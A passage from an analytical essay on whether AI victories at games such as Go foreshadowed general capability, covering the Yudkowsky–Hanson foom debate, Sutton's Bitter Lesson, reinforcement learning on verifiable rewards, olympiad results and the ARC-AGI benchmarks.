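The following year, MuZero partially tested Marcus's view. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi using a learned model of each game, so the rules mattered less than he thought, at least during lookahead. But MuZero kept the tree search, which he considered the most important built-in part.

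General capability depends partly on whether a system's built-in structure is specific to one task. The layout of a Go board is useful only for Go, but convolution also works for photographs. Marcus's argument about flexibility is stronger. A person who plays Go can say whether the position is symmetrical, try to lose territory on purpose, or switch to a board of another size, but AlphaZero could do none of this without retraining.

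### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The opposing argument accepts that the winning systems were narrow but treats their wins as evidence of how AI would develop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008 whether a single AI system might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected advanced AI to need many specialised parts and a lot of knowledge, built up by many companies. Yudkowsky expected a few design insights to matter much more.

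Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. It had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simple design. Within two years, programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than all of them, without any AI improving itself. He conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but argued that if progress had to be slow and needed many specialised parts, Go programs should not have improved this way.

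Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Broad systems combine many tools in complicated ways, and he doubted that one more tool was much evidence of how soon somebody would have enough of them. He thought progress, averaged over all fields, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

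Some of Yudkowsky's evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's TPU chips, but those were for playing. Training it took more computation than any other system on OpenAI's graph. The two years of fast progress also followed decades of slower work on Go programs. DeepMind's lead didn't last. Facebook matched its approach in 2018, and David Wu's KataGo did so a year later with far less computation. This is closer to Hanson's view that ideas spread between firms.

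The stronger part of Yudkowsky's argument is his point about simplicity, which language models later bore out. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat more specialised programs with a simple standard design and a lot of computing. These were broad systems, so they are better evidence against Hanson's objection than another game program would be. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that examples of single large innovations making a big difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The design behind language models looks like such an example. But several companies have built comparable models, so Hanson has been right so far that no single system would outgrow the rest.

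### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually levels off. Then a general method overtakes it by using much more computation, which keeps getting cheaper. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving without limit as computing grows.

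Sutton and Marcus agree about most of the facts of AlphaZero, though they seem to interpret it in opposite ways. Marcus counts tree search as built-in structure, while Sutton counts it as a general method and also accepts convolution. They disagree mainly about what to build next. Marcus wanted more innate structure, including ways of representing the world, while Sutton wanted to build in only methods for discovering such structure.

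All four of Sutton's examples had agreed measures of success, so they can't show that his lesson holds for work that lacks them. He also leaves out how much good ideas reduce the need for computing. Wu's 50-fold saving in computing came partly from inputs designed for Go, though Sutton does expect such inputs to help in the short run.

Language models support the lesson in one respect, because a general learning method with enormous computing power replaced many specialised language programs. But they learn from text, which is full of human knowledge. Sutton does not see them as fulfilling his essay. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he says that they still lack an infant's ability to generate new knowledge through experience.

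### Reward Is Enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton wrote with three DeepMind researchers two years after the essay, goes further by proposing that all the abilities people associate with intelligence can arise from maximising a reward in a sufficiently complex environment. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. These abilities don't need separate rewards because the squirrel would go hungry without them.

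Silver, Singh and colleagues use AlphaZero as their main example from AI. Earlier Go researchers treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all these parts of the game together, from only a reward for winning. In chess, the same reward produced different abilities, such as keeping the king safe. Silver and colleagues argue that richer environments would produce more abilities, and eventually general intelligence. They acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

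*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a quick reply from critics, objects to using a single number for reward. Suppose a kitchen robot earns one point for each clean plate and loses 50 for each injury. It should then accept an injury in exchange for 51 clean plates, which is surely not what its owner wants. Silver, Singh and colleagues had said that a single number can represent trade-offs and attitudes to risk. A better formula might therefore fix this case, but someone would have to devise it.

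Another critic, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says that its supporting examples are merely consistent with it. This seems largely fair, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, a supporter can always say that its environment was too simple or its training too short.

The lack of an estimate of how much experience an agent would need matters most when forecasting general capability from wins at games. AlphaGo Zero could play nearly five million games because a simulator ran them quickly. A squirrel is born with abilities that took evolution an enormous number of lifetimes to produce. Reward might be enough in principle for an artificial agent too, but learning could still take far too long in the real world, the only environment rich enough to teach it everything.

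### How breadth arrived

The first AI systems with real breadth came from predicting text, not from Go programs or from agents maximising a reward in a rich world. Silver and Sutton, who had both worked on *Reward is enough*, accept this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they write that game-playing agents never crossed from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Human text contains examples of a huge variety of tasks, and systems that learned from it became competent at many of them. Most researchers then dropped the older approach.

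Language models developed in the opposite order from game-playing systems. AlphaGo reached the level of the best humans at Go and could do nothing else. Language models could write a poem, summarise a contract and explain a physics problem before they could do any of these as well as an expert.

The argument for low general capability omitted the possibility that a system could gain general skills by learning to predict the next word. Its first premise survives in a modified form, since this training task has a clear score and the internet supplies a vast number of examples. Most of the useful skills that came with it did not meet both of these conditions. Writing a good letter of condolence, for example, has no exact score, but a model can learn from the many letters people have written.

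Chollet's case is also weaker against language models than against AlphaGo. The designers of language models did produce skill by using large amounts of data, as he described, but the data covered so many tasks that the models became broadly capable. How well they handle tasks unlike anything in their training is a separate question, and Chollet designed a test for it.

### Rewards that a computer can check

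Reinforcement learning returned once language models were good enough to practise on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each one by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the code. A correct solution earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A simple form of the update is

Δθ ∝ (r − r̄) · ∂ log p(solution | problem) / ∂θ

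where θ stands for the model's weights and r̄ is the average reward over all the attempts. This is nearly the rule that AlphaGo's policy network used during self-play. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

So the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Random typing would almost never produce a working program, just as random play rarely scored in Montezuma's Revenge. Training on human text first gives the model some initial success, which helps explain why broad ability came before expert performance.

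AlphaProof shows how much an AI system can improve through practice when its answers can be checked exactly. It helped DeepMind reach medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that verifies proofs.

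In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own. In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. Google's solved 10, and the best human team solved 11.

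These results don't establish superhuman ability in mathematics or programming. Five students had perfect scores at the Olympiad, so neither model was the best even in that contest. OpenAI beat every team at the ICPC, but by one problem out of 12, a margin as thin as in many of the short game matches. The contestants were also students, and contest problems have known solutions that take hours, while research can take years.

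The Olympiad result shows that expert-level work by AI is no longer limited to tasks with a perfect automatic checker, because a computer can't check an ordinary written proof as reliably as a formal one. But mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a short proof is correct, while people agree much less often about most essays.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built his own test, ARC, to measure learning instead of practised skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. AI systems did poorly on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, for several years, but *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models now score close to the maximum. The best entry in the 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%, according to *Definitional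 alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

High scores don't show whether a system learns efficiently. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *PotARCin* examines whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned the rule. If it has, it should be able to apply the rule to closely related grids.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the official tests on unpublished games. At the benchmark's release, the best AI systems scored under 1%, but low scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not last, and these may not either.

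*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a different worry, that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The newest version of ARC also meets the conditions under which AI systems succeeded in the 2010s, because its games have exact scores and run on a computer. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence of ability at unfamiliar work where nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

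### Whether the old conditions still apply

Jason Wei thinks that ease of checking still largely determines where AI will succeed. What he calls verifier's law states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that matter:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
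- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked, as well as marked right or wrong.

Go has the first four, and averaging many games provides the fifth. The list resembles the conditions behind the game victories, except that it doesn't list a simulator separately. A mathematics problem doesn't need one, because the model can practise by writing answers and having them checked.

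The law is too strong if taken literally. Anyone with a computer can check the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of most such numbers. Wei limits his prediction to tasks that are possible to solve, and it is hard to know in advance which tasks those are. More specifically, he predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within a few years.

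The evidence for the law is also biased toward checkable tasks. Wei points out that nearly all the popular AI tests of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a test without them would struggle to become popular. Researchers would therefore see progress most clearly on checkable tasks even if models were improving just as fast at everything else. The law is still plausible, because the training method described above needs some kind of check. But benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they appear for the "jagged edge" that Wei expects, with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

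Silver and Sutton expect AI to move beyond exact checks by learning from results in the real world. They suggest that a health assistant could use heart rate and hours of sleep as rewards, and a language tutor could use exam results. Such signals are plentiful but slow. If each result takes a month, an assistant with 100,000 users would need about four years to collect as many results as AlphaGo Zero got from its games in three days. A model that already knows a lot about health from reading might need far fewer, but it would also face a problem that AlphaGo Zero didn't have, because results such as sleep can change for reasons unrelated to the advice.
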